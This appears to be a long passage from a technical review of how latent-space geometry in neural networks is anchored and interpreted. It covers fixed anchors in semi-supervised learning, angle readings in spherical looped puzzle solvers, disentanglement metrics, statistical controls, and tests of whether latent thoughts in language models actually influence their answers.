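Semi-supervised learning trains a classifier on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. *Beyond Distribution Estimation* (Hou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a semi-supervised method called SAGE, which also fixes its anchors before training. Its K anchors form a regular simplex, the generalisation of an equilateral triangle. The cosine between any two anchors is −1/(K − 1), so three anchors in a plane are 120 degrees apart. SAGE's standard setting has 129 anchors in 128 dimensions, with every pair about 90.4 degrees apart. The orientation of the whole simplex is random.

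The 129 anchors do not correspond to classes, since CIFAR-10 has only ten. SAGE uses each photograph's coordinates relative to all the anchors to decide which photographs should have similar latent vectors. A separate classifier, trained on four labelled photographs per class, assigns the class names. With those 40 labels and 13,980 unlabelled photographs, SAGE reached 80.7% accuracy, against 72.8% for the best competing method. With one label per class, on an unbalanced collection, it reached 43.0%.

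Hou and colleagues credit the anchors with guiding the classes towards well-separated directions. Their formulas do not support this. Let the rows of a matrix P be the anchors. For a full simplex, PᵀP is a multiple of the identity, the condition under which relative descriptions preserve inner products. The descriptions a₁ and a₂ of two latent vectors z₁ and z₂ then satisfy

a₁·a₂ = 0.82 z₁·z₂

in the standard setting. The anchors have dropped out except for the constant, and no other part of the loss contains them. Turning the simplex to a new orientation would not change the training loss at all. Unless the code differs from the formulas, the good results must come from other parts of the method. The accuracy in one test also changed only moderately, between 63.9% and 66.8%, when the researchers varied the number of anchors from 50 to 200.

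SAGE's 40 labels aren't directly comparable with the 83 for red, because the two papers count labels differently. SAGE counts distinct photographs, each shown more than 400,000 times during training. Its labels also cover every class, while the 83 cover only red.

### Named anchors without fixed positions

*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) uses far more labels. It predicts medical outcomes for groups of patients who have taken different tests. Each group has its own encoder, and all the encoders feed one shared classifier.

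Groups that share a classifier can still have different geometries. The researchers prove that each encoder could add a constant to its latent vectors, moving its patients to a region of their own where a flexible classifier could treat them separately. If one hospital's patients had latent values between 0 and 1 and another's had values between 100 and 101, every prediction could stay the same, but distances between patients from different hospitals would be meaningless.

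Konti and colleagues therefore learn one anchor per outcome, with a centre and a spread for each latent coordinate. An alignment term pulls patients with that outcome from every group towards the same centre and spread. A separation term draws random points from each anchor and penalises anchors whose points the classifier assigns to the wrong outcome. The alignment term uses every training patient's outcome label, and one of the three data sets has 17,005 people.

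The clearest effect was on EMBED, a collection of breast images with four ordered grades of tissue density. The average distance between groups fell from 0.78 to 0.27 standard deviations. With anchors, 76% of test records were closest to the anchor of their own grade, compared with 67% that were closest to their own grade's average in a model without anchors. This share stayed at 68.4% on one of the other two data sets and fell from 79.5% to 77.3% on the other.

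In a plot of the two main directions of the EMBED latent space, the four anchors nearly coincide. This is consistent with the 76%, because the plot leaves out 62 of the 64 dimensions and its scale depends on the spread of all the records. The separation term also allows anchors to be close together, as long as their spreads are small enough for the classifier to tell them apart. An anchor's position can therefore be hard to interpret even when its name is clear.

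The anchors did not reliably improve predictions either. When the researchers added them to their preferred training objective, the gap between the worst group's loss and its estimated optimum shrank in two of six settings and grew in the other four. The researchers suggest that a patient's position relative to the anchors could help explain a prediction, but did not test this.

### What each label fixes

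An anchor can have a known position without having a name, as in SAGE. The outcome anchors are named from the start, but their positions aren't known until training ends. Sparse Concept Anchoring gives red both a name and a known position, because its labels tie a named set of examples to a direction chosen in advance.

How much of the latent space gets a name depends on which concepts have labels, and hardly at all on how many labels each one has. For the four-coordinate colour model, one can work out which changes to the latent space would leave the loss the same:

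| Labels | What they fix | What remains free |
|---|---|---|
| none | nothing | any rotation or reflection |
| vibrant | the plane of the colour wheel | turning or mirroring the wheel, and turning or mirroring the other two axes |
| red | the direction of red | any rotation or reflection of the other three axes |
| red and vibrant | both | mirroring the wheel about red, and turning or mirroring the other two axes |

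Fraser and Wielopolski also trained a model with labels only for vibrant colours. Deleting its first two axes raised the errors for red, lime, cyan and purple by 0.16 to 0.33 and left black, grey and white intact. Those two axes formed a known plane for vibrant colours, but nothing determined where red would lie within it.

In a latent space with d coordinates, anchoring k independent directions leaves the remaining d − k dimensions free to rotate or reflect in any way. Naming every direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions would take about 1,000 labelled concepts, or about 83,000 labels if each concept needed as many as red. A designer who cares about only a few concepts can leave the rest free. More labels for red would make its position more reliable, but fixing which way the hues run around the wheel takes labels for another hue, such as yellow, just as the ring of months needed a second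 month.

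## Reading a puzzle-solving network by its angles to its input

When a network receives a puzzle cell by cell, the input vector for each cell can serve as that cell's anchor. No one has to choose the anchor, and its meaning is already known, such as a wall at this position or the digit 7. The anchor angle then measures how far the network has turned a cell's state away from its input vector.

Zela and colleagues read their Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners this way. They adapted a network from *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026), which works in ordinary Euclidean space, where vectors can have any length.

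### A loop that stops when the states stop moving

A looped transformer applies one small block of layers repeatedly, while an ordinary transformer passes its hidden states through a fixed stack of layers. Looping lets the network use more computation on harder puzzles. Both networks keep a vector of 512 numbers for each cell, so there are 81 vectors for a Sudoku and 900 for a 30-by-30 maze. After any iteration, a linear readout can turn each vector into an answer for its cell, such as a digit or "path".

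A fixed point is a set of states that the loop leaves unchanged. If x stands for the inputs and F for one pass through the loop, then

z* = F(z*; x).

For example, if you type any number into a pocket calculator and keep pressing the cosine key (in radians), the display settles at about 0.739, which is its own cosine. Looped networks don't always settle like this. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports that *HRM*, an earlier puzzle solver, kept a stable answer only about 75% of the time on Sudokus with just one cell or one row missing. It often reached the right answer and then changed it to a wrong one.

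The spherical network starts from random unit vectors and repeats four steps:

1. Move each state a fraction λ of the way along the shortest arc towards its input. On mazes, training raised λ to 0.575, so a state 100 degrees from its input moves to 42.5 degrees.
2. Apply the block, which uses the layers of nGPT and therefore keeps every vector at length one. Its attention layers let cells exchange information. The output is a proposal for each cell's next state.
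3. Measure the angle between each cell's proposal and its state before step 1. If the largest of these angles is below 8.1 degrees, stop.
4. Otherwise, turn each state a fraction η of the way towards its proposal and start again. The fraction begins at 1 and shrinks whenever the largest angle has failed to improve for five iterations.

Because step 3 uses the state from before the pull, a settled state can still be far from its input. For example, an empty maze cell that settles at 113 degrees from its input moves to 48 degrees in step 1, and the block then returns it to 113 degrees.

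Step 4 keeps the state from swinging back and forth forever. Suppose the proposal always overshoots the fixed point by as much as the current state falls short of it. With η = 1, a state 10 degrees to one side of the fixed point jumps to 10 degrees on the other side and back forever, but with η = 1/2 it lands on the fixed point. When Zela and colleagues held η at 1 for 1,000 iterations, 37% of the mazes and all the Sudokus failed to meet the stopping condition.

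A loop on a sphere may have no fixed point. For example, rotating a circle moves every point on it. Zela and colleagues prove that the pull towards the input guarantees a fixed point if the block is continuous and never outputs the exact opposite of an input. After the pull, every state lies within (1 − λ) × 180 degrees of its input. The points within that angle form a cap that can be flattened into a ball, and by Brouwer's theorem, any continuous map from a ball into itself leaves some point in place.

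The theorem doesn't show that the fixed point is unique or that it solves the puzzle. Zela and colleagues ran one trained network without step 4 on 32 Sudokus, using eight different starting states for each. All eight runs ended in the same state for 72% of the puzzles. For the others, the anchor angles might depend on the starting state.

### The readings

To measure the angles, Zela and colleagues switched off the stopping rule and ran the loop for 400 iterations on Sudokus and 1,000 on mazes. The table gives the approximate final angles.

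| Puzzle | Cells | Input | Angle to the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| maze | start and goal | start or goal | 80° |
| maze | walls | wall | 90° |
| maze | on the path | free cell | 102° |
| maze | empty | free cell | 113° |
| Sudoku, solved | clues | digit | 52° |
| Sudoku, solved | blanks | blank | 88° |
| Sudoku, unsolved | clues | digit | 65° |
| Sudoku, unsolved | blanks | blank | 92° |

The maze result is the most informative because path cells and empty cells receive the same input token, so the network has to compute which cells are on the path. In the Euclidean network, the angles for all classes of maze cell fell between 70 and 87 degrees, and path and empty cells were only a few degrees apart. On Sudokus, the same network's angles for clues and blanks differed by about 6 degrees, compared with 35 in the spherical network.

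Incomplete convergence can't explain the 11-degree gap between path and empty cells. Although the stopping rule tolerates 8.1 degrees, the long runs on the example mazes ended within 0.14 degrees of a fixed point that another solver had found to numerical precision. The spread within each class matters more, but Zela and colleagues show it only in histograms and don't report how often a cut-off of, say, 107 degrees would classify a free cell correctly.

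They also tested Mini-ARC, a set of puzzles on 5-by-5 coloured grids in which the network has to apply an unstated rule that changes some of the cells. Here they scored the angles by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen rewritten cell has a larger angle than a randomly chosen unchanged one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For example, if the rewritten cells are at 110, 104 and 95 degrees and the unchanged ones at 100 and 90, the rewritten cell has the larger angle in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

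The average AUC was 0.81 for the spherical network and 0.51 for the Euclidean one. The Euclidean angles could still contain information despite the low average, because their order flipped from task to task. An AUC of 0.9 on one task and 0.1 on the next averages 0.5, even though the angles separate the cells well on both. But a reader wouldn't know in advance which end of the scale meant "rewritten".

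The meaning of the spherical network's angles has to be worked out separately for each kind of puzzle. In Mini-ARC and Sudoku, cells whose answers differ from their inputs have larger angles. In Sudoku, these are the blanks, which receive new digits, while clues keep theirs. In mazes, however, a path cell changes from "free" to "path" but ends up closer to its input than an empty cell, which doesn't change. The angle also leaves out most of the answer, since an angle of 88 degrees marks a Sudoku cell as blank without indicating which digit belongs there.

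### Why the Euclidean network's angles show less

The Euclidean network does distinguish clues from blanks, but mainly by the lengths of their vectors, which an angle ignores.

Length may well be useful to that network, because each layer adds its output to the existing vector and a longer vector is harder to turn. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns a vector of length 1 by 45 degrees, but a vector of length 10 by only about 6 degrees. The network can therefore use length to control how easily a cell's state changes direction, and the training loss doesn't penalize this.

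On the sphere, any difference between clues and blanks has to appear in direction, but not necessarily in the anchor angle. The anchor angle may not reflect most of the state's movement. Zela and colleagues plotted the state's path through the latent space for selected cells. The two directions in which the state moved most were nearly perpendicular to the anchor, with cosines of about 0.05, so movement along them hardly changes the anchor angle.

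The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the sphere. For the Sudoku and maze readings, Zela and colleagues compared the spherical networks with ones that Movahedi and colleagues had released. The two sets differed in regularisation as well as geometry and, for Sudoku, in their training puzzles.

### What the sphere does to accuracy

The spherical network solved 96.6% of the test puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudokus, and 87.9% of the test mazes in Maze-Hard. The published figures for the Euclidean network are 94.2% and 87.0%. On Mini-ARC, the spherical network scored 59.1%, against 55.0% for a Euclidean network that Zela and colleagues trained themselves.

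The Sudoku figures are not directly comparable. Movahedi and colleagues trained on 1,000 distinct puzzles with 1,000 variants of each, made by steps such as swapping digits or rows. Zela and colleagues used 5,000 puzzles with 200 variants each. That is the same number of training examples but five times as many distinct puzzles. They also trained both networks on both sets:

| Training puzzles | Euclidean, published | Euclidean, retrained | Spherical |
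|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1,000 | 94.2% | 78.5% | 87.0% at its best, 12.2% at the end |
| 5,000 × 200 | not reported | 78.4% | 92.8% |

The 96.6% comes from a longer run on the larger set, with λ fixed at 0.1 and a different learning-rate schedule. On the smaller set, the spherical network did better than the retrained Euclidean network but worse than the published Euclidean result, and then its training collapsed. The extra puzzles made no difference to the Euclidean network. But the retrained Euclidean network scored almost 16 points below its published result, so it is a doubtful baseline.

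On mazes, the lead of 0.9 points amounts to nine mazes out of 1,000. Shen, Su and Kyrillidis (2026), in *One Model, Two Roles*, trained variants of a related looped network with five seeds each and found standard deviations of up to 6.4 points on mazes and 5.5 on Sudokus. Zela and colleagues trained each model with a single seed, so their results do not show that the sphere improves accuracy. The results do suggest that any loss of accuracy is small, which is enough for a designer who wants the sphere for its readable angles.

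### Does the angle reveal a wrong answer?

In Sudokus the network failed to solve, both clues and blanks ended at larger angles to their inputs than in solved ones, and the clue angles of the two groups hardly overlapped. Zela and colleagues conclude that the angle can be used to detect wrong answers without labels. Applying a cut-off between 52 and 65 degrees would require no labels, but choosing it required knowing which puzzles the network had solved.

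There were also few unsolved puzzles to learn from. The main text gives the sample size as 512 puzzles, but the appendix gives it as 128. At the error rates of the two main Sudoku runs, a random sample of 512 would contain about 17 to 37 unsolved puzzles, and a sample of 128 would contain about 4 to 9.

The loop's own stopping rule is a strong alternative to the anchor angle for detecting errors. In a test on 1,000 Sudokus, the loop stopped on 750 and had solved all of them. It was still running on the other 250 after 1,000 iterations, and had solved 209 of those and failed on 41. The states had not settled on any of the unsolved puzzles, so a larger anchor angle may be a sign of unsettled states rather than of error.

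The maze results support this explanation. On mazes, the loop often settles on wrong answers too, and the angles no longer help. The angles in the 438 solved mazes overlapped with those in the 74 unsolved ones for every class of cell. Showing that the angle adds something on Sudoku would require checking whether it separates the 41 failures from the 209 late successes, which Zela and colleagues don't report.

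The network may have correctly solved some of the mazes counted as wrong, however. Movahedi and colleagues describe the mazes as having unique solutions, but *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) points out that a maze in this collection can have several shortest paths while the target marks only one. A network that found another shortest path would be marked wrong, and there would be no reason to expect unusual angles. The same ambiguity would put some cells on valid shortest paths in the "empty" class.

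### What the angles have not been shown to do

Separating clues from blanks is a weak test of reading the network by its angles, because the input already marks each cell as a clue or a blank. The angle shows only that the network has preserved this distinction. The maze path is a better test because the input doesn't contain it.

The training targets contain the path. Every six iterations, the loss rewarded the readout for distinguishing path cells from empty ones, so the states had to differ in some direction that the readout could use. Surprisingly, the difference also appears in the states' angles to the input.

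This could be partly luck. A linear readout classifies a cell as "path" or "empty" by projecting its state onto a single direction. If that direction happens to point partly towards the input vector for a free cell, path cells will tend to settle closer to their inputs than empty cells do. With another seed, it might point partly away, and path cells would settle farther from their inputs than empty cells.

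Zela and colleagues used the known cell classes to interpret the angles, but this matters little for mazes. The input identifies the free cells. If their angles form two clear groups and one group traces a route from start to goal, a person can label that group by looking at the map.

The appendix does not directly test whether the network uses the angle. Zela and colleagues intervened on trained networks by swapping the solver, which changes how the loop reaches a fixed point, and by overriding λ. On Sudoku, with λ above about 0.7, the loop quickly settled on a state that no longer solved the puzzle. This shows that too strong a pull towards the input does harm. But changing λ alters everything the block receives, so the experiment cannot show that the angle caused the harm.

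A direct test would change the angle alone. Any state z at an angle α from its input x can be written as

z = cos(α) x + sin(α) e,

where e is a unit vector perpendicular to x. For a path cell, one could raise α from 102 to 113 degrees, keep e the same, and see whether the readout changes its answer to "empty". Turning the state by 11 degrees in random directions would serve as a control. The reverse experiment would keep α at 102 degrees and replace e with the perpendicular part from an empty cell. If the answer changed only in the reverse experiment, the angle would be a visible trace of a decision that the network represents elsewhere.

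The control matters because information that can be read from a network's states may have no special role in its computation. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, could read broken Sudoku rules and valid maze paths from HRM's states with roughly 90% accuracy, but removing the directions they used did no more damage than removing random ones.

If the loop's fixed point attracts nearby states, later iterations may undo a single change to α, and the final answer would stay the same even if the network uses the angle. To avoid this, an experimenter would have to decode the answer immediately after the change or reset α at every iteration.

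## Testing the interpretation against known states

Zela and colleagues interpreted the angles in their maze network only after measuring them. Such an interpretation may be correct, but the data that suggested it can't also confirm it. A proper test requires specifying the expected relation in advance, checking it on states that weren't used to find it, and comparing the result with what a meaningless latent space would give.

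### Writing the claim down first

For the disc pictures, a testable claim might be that the anchor angle increases evenly as the disc moves right, from 0 degrees at the left edge to 90 degrees at the right edge, and that height and brightness change the angle by less than 3 degrees. This claim could fail in several ways, so it is a better test than "the latent space captures position," which is so vague that it could hardly fail.

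Writing the claim down matters because a network has so many places to look. Twelve layers of 64 coordinates give 768 correlations with any state, and about 38 of them would pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05 by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper describes a similar test on a language model with random weights. Some directions in the model's activations correlated with whether film reviews were positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Psychologists responded to similar problems with preregistration, the practice of publishing the hypothesis and analysis before seeing the results.

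The true states must come from outside the network, such as from a simulator or measurements of the scene. They should vary independently in the test pictures. For example, if the discs on the right are always brighter, an angle that tracks only brightness will pass a test of position.

### Matching the measure to the claim

Suppose four pictures show a disc at true positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, and an encoder with one latent coordinate places them at 0, 1, 4 and 9. The encoder preserves their order, but the gaps between neighbours are 1, 3 and 5 when they should be equal. Some distances are also in the wrong order. The last two pictures are 5 apart in the latent space and the first and third are 4 apart, although the true distances are 1 and 2 respectively.

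Whether this encoder passes depends on the measure. Rank correlation compares only the order of the values, so it gives a perfect 1. Ordinary correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, gives 0.96. A more demanding measure, the correlation between the true distances for every pair of states (1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 1) and the corresponding latent distances (1, 4, 9, 3, 8, 5), gives 0.81.

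Procrustes analysis shifts, rotates and reflects the latent points, and usually rescales them all by the same factor, until they lie as close as possible to the true ones. The error is the difference that remains. Here the best fit puts the pictures at 0.43, 0.73, 1.65 and 3.18, which leaves 8% of the variance in the true positions unexplained. Procrustes error suits claims about distances between states because the adjustments it allows preserve the ratios between those distances. The R² of a linear fit, the share of variance that the fit explains, is a less strict measure because it can be 1 even after the tenfold stretch that turned an angle of 45 degrees into 84.

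If the claim gives numerical values for the angles, the best measure is often the average difference in degrees between the predicted and observed angles. A correlation can be perfect even when every observed angle is twice the predicted one, and someone relying on the predictions would then misjudge every position.

The four pictures fit the rule "latent value = position squared" exactly. Revising the claim to match this rule is fine if the revised claim gets its own test, such as whether a disc at position 4 has a latent value of 16.

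Other measures test whether each factor has its own latent coordinate. The matched-factor correlation, usually called the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), is the highest average absolute correlation that can be obtained by pairing factors with coordinates.

The mutual information gap (MIG) is based on how much each coordinate reduces uncertainty about a factor. For each factor, it subtracts the second-largest reduction from the largest and divides by the factor's total uncertainty, then averages the results over the factors. If size has 2 bits of uncertainty and the two best coordinates individually reduce it by 1.5 and 0.5 bits, the gap for size is (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5.

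DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) trains a predictor for each factor and records how much the predictor relies on each coordinate. Disentanglement is high if each coordinate matters for only one factor, completeness is high if each factor depends on only one coordinate, and informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions. For one coordinate, disentanglement is 1 minus the entropy of its importances, scaled so that an even split gives zero. With two factors, a coordinate with importances of 0.9 for hue and 0.1 for size scores 0.53.

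The table compares the stretched line with a square of disc positions that the encoder reproduces exactly, except for a turn of 45 degrees.

| Measure | Stretched line | Turned square |
|---|---|---|
| MCC with rank correlation | 1 | 0.70 |
| MCC with ordinary correlation | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| correlation of pairwise distances | 0.81 | 1 |
| Procrustes error | 8% | 0 |
| MIG and DCI disentanglement | need at least two factors | 0 |

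The turned square is perfect for comparing distances but useless for getting one coordinate per factor. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) accordingly uses MCC where the theory guarantees separate factors, and R² after alignment where it guarantees only the subspace that contains them. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) fits a small neural network from each coordinate to each factor and averages the best R² values. This measures whether some coordinate determines each factor, but the stretched line would again score 1.

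### When the scores mislead

In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested such scores on artificial encoders, choosing how each encoder related to the true factors. Every score they tested failed in at least one common situation.

MCC rises when the factors are correlated, even if the encoder mixes them. If an encoder maps two factors of equal variance, x and y, to the coordinates 2x + y and x + 2y, the MCC is 0.89 when the factors are independent and 0.98 when their correlation is 0.8. MCC also counts only matched pairs, so an encoder that kept one factor out of ten still scored 1. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) avoids much of the problem with correlated factors by matching coordinates to concepts on one data set and computing the correlations on another, in which the concepts are uncorrelated.

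MCC can also be too low. When Joshi and colleagues represented each factor by its sine and cosine, MCC fell to about 0.85, and with ten coordinates per factor it fell to about 0.65, although the factors were fully recoverable. A low MCC is therefore weak evidence against a circular latent space. DCI disentanglement stayed near 1 for these representations, but for an encoder that mixed its factors, it rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of coordinates grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors.

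Pure noise can also score well. Joshi and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 for random numbers with half as many coordinates as test samples. This is surprisingly high, since their approximation, √(2 ln m / n) for m coordinates and n samples, gives only about 0.21 for 100 coordinates and 200 samples. Whatever the typical size of the effect, they are right to recommend scoring a noise encoder of the same size on the same number of samples and reporting the result. In all their tests, R² on held-out data stayed near zero for noise.

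### Four controls

A high score means little until we know what the same analysis gives when the claim is false.

| Control | What to change | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| random anchors | replace the chosen anchor with others drawn at random | the chosen anchor has a special relation to the state |
| untrained encoder | keep the architecture but use random weights | training produced the geometry |
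| shuffled states | reassign the true states to the pictures at random | the agreement is more than chance |
| raw input | measure the same distances between the pictures themselves | the encoder created the geometry |

Random anchors should include the encodings of random examples as well as random directions. In a space of 512 coordinates, 95% of random directions lie within about 5 degrees of perpendicular to any given state, so almost any real example will look informative by comparison. If random examples work as well as the chosen anchor, the space may still be well organised, but the chosen anchor is not especially informative.

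An untrained encoder can do well because random weights often roughly preserve the distances between inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a statistical test against many randomised networks. If training had no effect, a trained encoder would outscore all 99 random encoders in a comparison only 1 time in 100. In the paper's probing experiments, such tests removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. The paper also suggests weaker alterations, such as resetting one block of layers or applying a random rotation. A rotation is a control for claims about single coordinates but not for claims about angles, which it leaves unchanged.

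Four states are too few for a shuffling test. They have 24 possible orders, so an encoder that placed the pictures at random would get the order right once in 24 attempts, or once in 12 if a reversed order also counts. A test of pairwise distances should shuffle the states and then recompute the distances, because shuffling the distances themselves would treat the 4,950 pairs among 100 pictures as independent, even though each picture appears in 99 of them. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses shuffled scores to set the zero point of its similarity measures, because wide networks can look similar by chance.

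Raw pictures are a weak baseline for discs too far apart to overlap, because the distance between the pictures stops growing as the discs move further apart. An encoder whose distances keep growing improves on that baseline. But when the input measures a state directly, distances in the raw data may well match the state better than the encoder's do.

These tests need to be repeated on separately trained models. Testing one model on a thousand pictures can show what that model does, but it gives only one result about the training method. For this reason, Syrota and colleagues trained 30 models to compare the stability of two distances. Any average across models should include the failed runs.

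### One physical state, two sets of measurements

In *Constrained latent state modeling*, Quellec (2026) tests many combinations of training constraints on a simulated system whose state is completely known. A point moves inside a box, and its state consists of two position coordinates and two velocities. The network receives 12 noisy measurements rather than the state itself, and some of these measurements depend on sensor faults, such as a wrong scale or a constant offset. The faults stay the same throughout a trajectory and come from one of four groups.

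The training loss combines six terms:

- predicting future measurements
- reconstructing the current ones
- making each latent vector predictable from the one before
- keeping latent values small
- hiding the fault group from a classifier
- keeping the latent coordinates varied and uncorrelated

Quellec tried 200 combinations of weights, each with five seeds. The evaluation used measures other than the training loss, because a model can satisfy a loss term without having the property the term is meant to encourage.

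In the most direct test, Quellec simulated one physical trajectory and measured it twice, with different sensor faults. An encoder that represents the physical state should give nearly the same latent vectors both times. Training never used these pairs. The table shows the distance between paired vectors relative to the scale of the latent space, alongside three other measures. Random guessing would identify the fault group 25% of the time.

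| Model | Error in predicting all 12 measurements | R² of a linear readout of the state | Difference between paired vectors | Fault group guessed from the latent vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prediction term only | 0.017 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 99% |
| predictable steps only | 0.427 | 0.09 | 1.80 | 51% |
| lowest prediction error | 0.014 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 99.5% |
| best readout of the state | 0.093 | 0.85 | 0.018 | 27% |
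| smallest paired difference | 0.437 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 28% |

The model trained only for predictable steps predicted those steps almost perfectly, with an error of 0.000008, but its latent vectors contained almost no information about the state that a linear readout could recover. The sensor faults never change within a trajectory, so they are the easiest thing to predict from one step to the next, and the model may have represented little else.

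The main trade-off was between predicting the measurements and ignoring the sensor faults. Quellec calculated that a latent space with no information about the faults could not reduce the prediction error below about 0.089. The model with the best readout of the state came close to this limit, and the models with much lower errors had to use information about the faults. This conflict arose because the targets included measurements that the faults affect. When Quellec trained models to predict and reconstruct only the six unaffected measurements, and removed the term that hides the fault group, a classifier could guess the group only 26% of the time, and the future state remained readable with an R² of 0.95. But choosing those six measurements required knowing how the sensors worked.

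Hiding the fault group from one classifier did not remove it from the latent vector. For the model with the best readout, accuracy rose from 27% to 53% when the classifier also received the true state. If a latent vector puts the point at 3.2, the point may be there, or it may be at 3.0 with a sensor that adds 0.2, and distinguishing the two requires knowing the true position.

A measure of whether neighbours in the latent space are also neighbours in reality would have missed much of this. It gave 0.954 for the model with the lowest prediction error and 0.963 for the one with the smallest paired difference, although the two models' paired differences were about a factor of eighty apart. None of the measures tests angles or long distances, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether anchor angles would be readable.

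The raw measurements were also a strong baseline. A nonlinear readout from the six unaffected measurements recovered the state with an R² of 0.948, compared with 0.849 for the best linear readout from a latent space in the table. The comparison is not quite fair, because the raw readout was nonlinear and the tables give no linear readout of the raw measurements. Quellec presents the system as a deliberately simple illustration and does not claim the same trade-offs will appear in real data.

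### When nobody knows the true states

Faremi and colleagues could not check their four clusters of scalp maps against true brain states, because no simulator provides those states for brain recordings. They used several partial substitutes instead. They compared 486 model designs, with 3 to 20 clusters, on recordings from ten people.

Some of their criteria measure how distinct the clusters are. The silhouette compares a point's average distance a to its own cluster with its average distance b to the nearest other cluster:

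(b − a) / max(a, b).

With four clusters, the average silhouette was 0.229. If every point had this value, each would be only about 23% closer to its own cluster than to the next one, so the paper's description of the clusters as "well-separated" seems generous. Three related indices (Davies–Bouldin, Calinski–Harabasz and Dunn) also compare the spread within clusters with the separation between them, so they are not independent evidence. Another criterion, global explained variance, measures how much of the recorded signal the cluster maps account for, giving more weight to moments when the signal is strong.

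Explained variance and silhouette point to different numbers of states. Going from 3 to 11 clusters raised the explained variance from 0.710 to 0.798 but lowered the silhouette from 0.234 to 0.158. Adding clusters nearly always improves the fit to a recording and usually leaves the clusters less separated, so neither trend shows how many states the brain has.

The criteria can expose a bad model, and the decoded maps can be compared with earlier work, but some of the results that seem to support the interpretation came from the training. The loss rewarded equal use of the clusters, so their balanced sizes are not evidence about the brain. The researchers also used the silhouette and the explained variance to decide when to stop training, and the explained variance to choose the best design.

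Correlations between the four decoded maps ranged from 0.54 to 0.92, ignoring sign. Faremi and colleagues suggest that the signs capture contrasts in polarity, but their method treats a map and its sign-reversed copy as one state, so two maps with a correlation of 0.92 are nearly duplicates. Without ground truth, researchers could at least plant known states in simulated recordings and check whether the method finds the right number.

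### When a visible pattern does not explain behaviour

A pattern can correspond to the true states without helping to produce the output. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) studied language models that reason through latent vectors, called latent thoughts, instead of written steps. One such model, Coconut, feeds each hidden state back in as the next input and learns in stages to replace written steps with latent thoughts. Another, CODI, learns to compress written reasoning into latent thoughts.

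Earlier researchers had found that Coconut seemed to search through several nodes before selecting the right one when answering questions about paths through a graph. Researchers had also decoded CODI's latent thoughts on arithmetic problems into intermediate results, as if the model were using a scratchpad.

Aswal and colleagues looked for the same patterns in matched controls based on GPT-2. One control kept Coconut's training stages but replaced the latent thoughts that feed back into the model with fixed learned tokens. It showed the search pattern just as clearly. Another kept the feedback but mixed up the training stages, and the pattern reversed. The training stages therefore explain the search pattern better than the feedback does. The scratchpad pattern also appeared in models without CODI's training method.

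The researchers then removed the latent thoughts and measured accuracy.

| Model | Graph questions, with → without thoughts | Arithmetic, with → without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% → 97.8% | 35.7% → 7.7% |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 96.0% → 91.8% | 30.8% → 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% → 80.0% | 41.8% → 25.6% |
| fixed tokens | 95.4% → 95.6% | 26.4% → 21.4% |

Coconut's search pattern appeared on the task where removing its latent thoughts made almost no difference to performance. On arithmetic, removing them severely hurt Coconut's performance but helped the version with mixed stages.

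Removing the thoughts can't by itself show that they had no influence, because the model may have another way to reach the answer. So Aswal and colleagues copied activations from one question into a run on a second question with a different answer, and measured how far this restored the first question's output. On graph questions, copying the activations for the question's words had a measurable effect, but copying the thoughts did not. On arithmetic, copying all the thoughts together restored the first question's output most strongly in Coconut, its mixed-stage version and CODI.

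They also looked for the directions in which small changes to a thought had the largest effect on the loss. For Coconut on graph questions, about 12 of 768 dimensions captured 95% of this sensitivity. The part of each thought in those dimensions had only 2.6% of the thought's length, so a plot of the main directions of variation would probably miss it. Removing that part left accuracy intact. Amplifying it by a large factor changed answers far more often than amplifying a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, even though the random amplification changes the thought more, because 12 random dimensions would contain about 12% of its length. However, the strongest amplification was a hundredfold, and the researchers acknowledge that such interventions can push a model into states it would never normally reach.

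On arithmetic, removing the sensitive directions lowered accuracy, while removing random directions did not. Amplifying either kind changed answers about equally often, so without the random directions as a control, the amplification results would have looked like evidence for a special subspace.

The geometric result was less general than the abstract suggests. In GPT-2, the sensitive directions stayed nearly the same from one thought to the next when the thoughts mattered little, and turned more when they mattered a lot. For Coconut, the similarity between successive steps was 0.97 on graph questions and 0.51 on arithmetic, where 1 means identical directions. In Llama-3.2-1B, it was 0.86 on graph questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, even though removing the thoughts lowered arithmetic accuracy from 33.2% to 12.1%. The researchers report in their appendix that the relation does not hold in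 Llama, so steady directions there are not a reliable sign that the thoughts are unimportant.

### What the available interventions can identify

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that what researchers can identify in a model depends on the interventions available to them. They compare two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them reveals no difference, but a magnet does. Similarly, if topic and sentiment always change together in a set of texts, no analysis of those texts can separate the model's representations of the two.

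They also distinguish observing activations, which can establish a correlation, from changing them, which can establish an average effect on the output. Neither establishes what the model would have done on a particular input if an activation had been different, because that requires further assumptions about what stays fixed. An effect also doesn't show that the changed component is necessary, since another part of the network may be able to perform the same function. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They call these "potential gaps" because words such as "encodes" have both weak and strong meanings.

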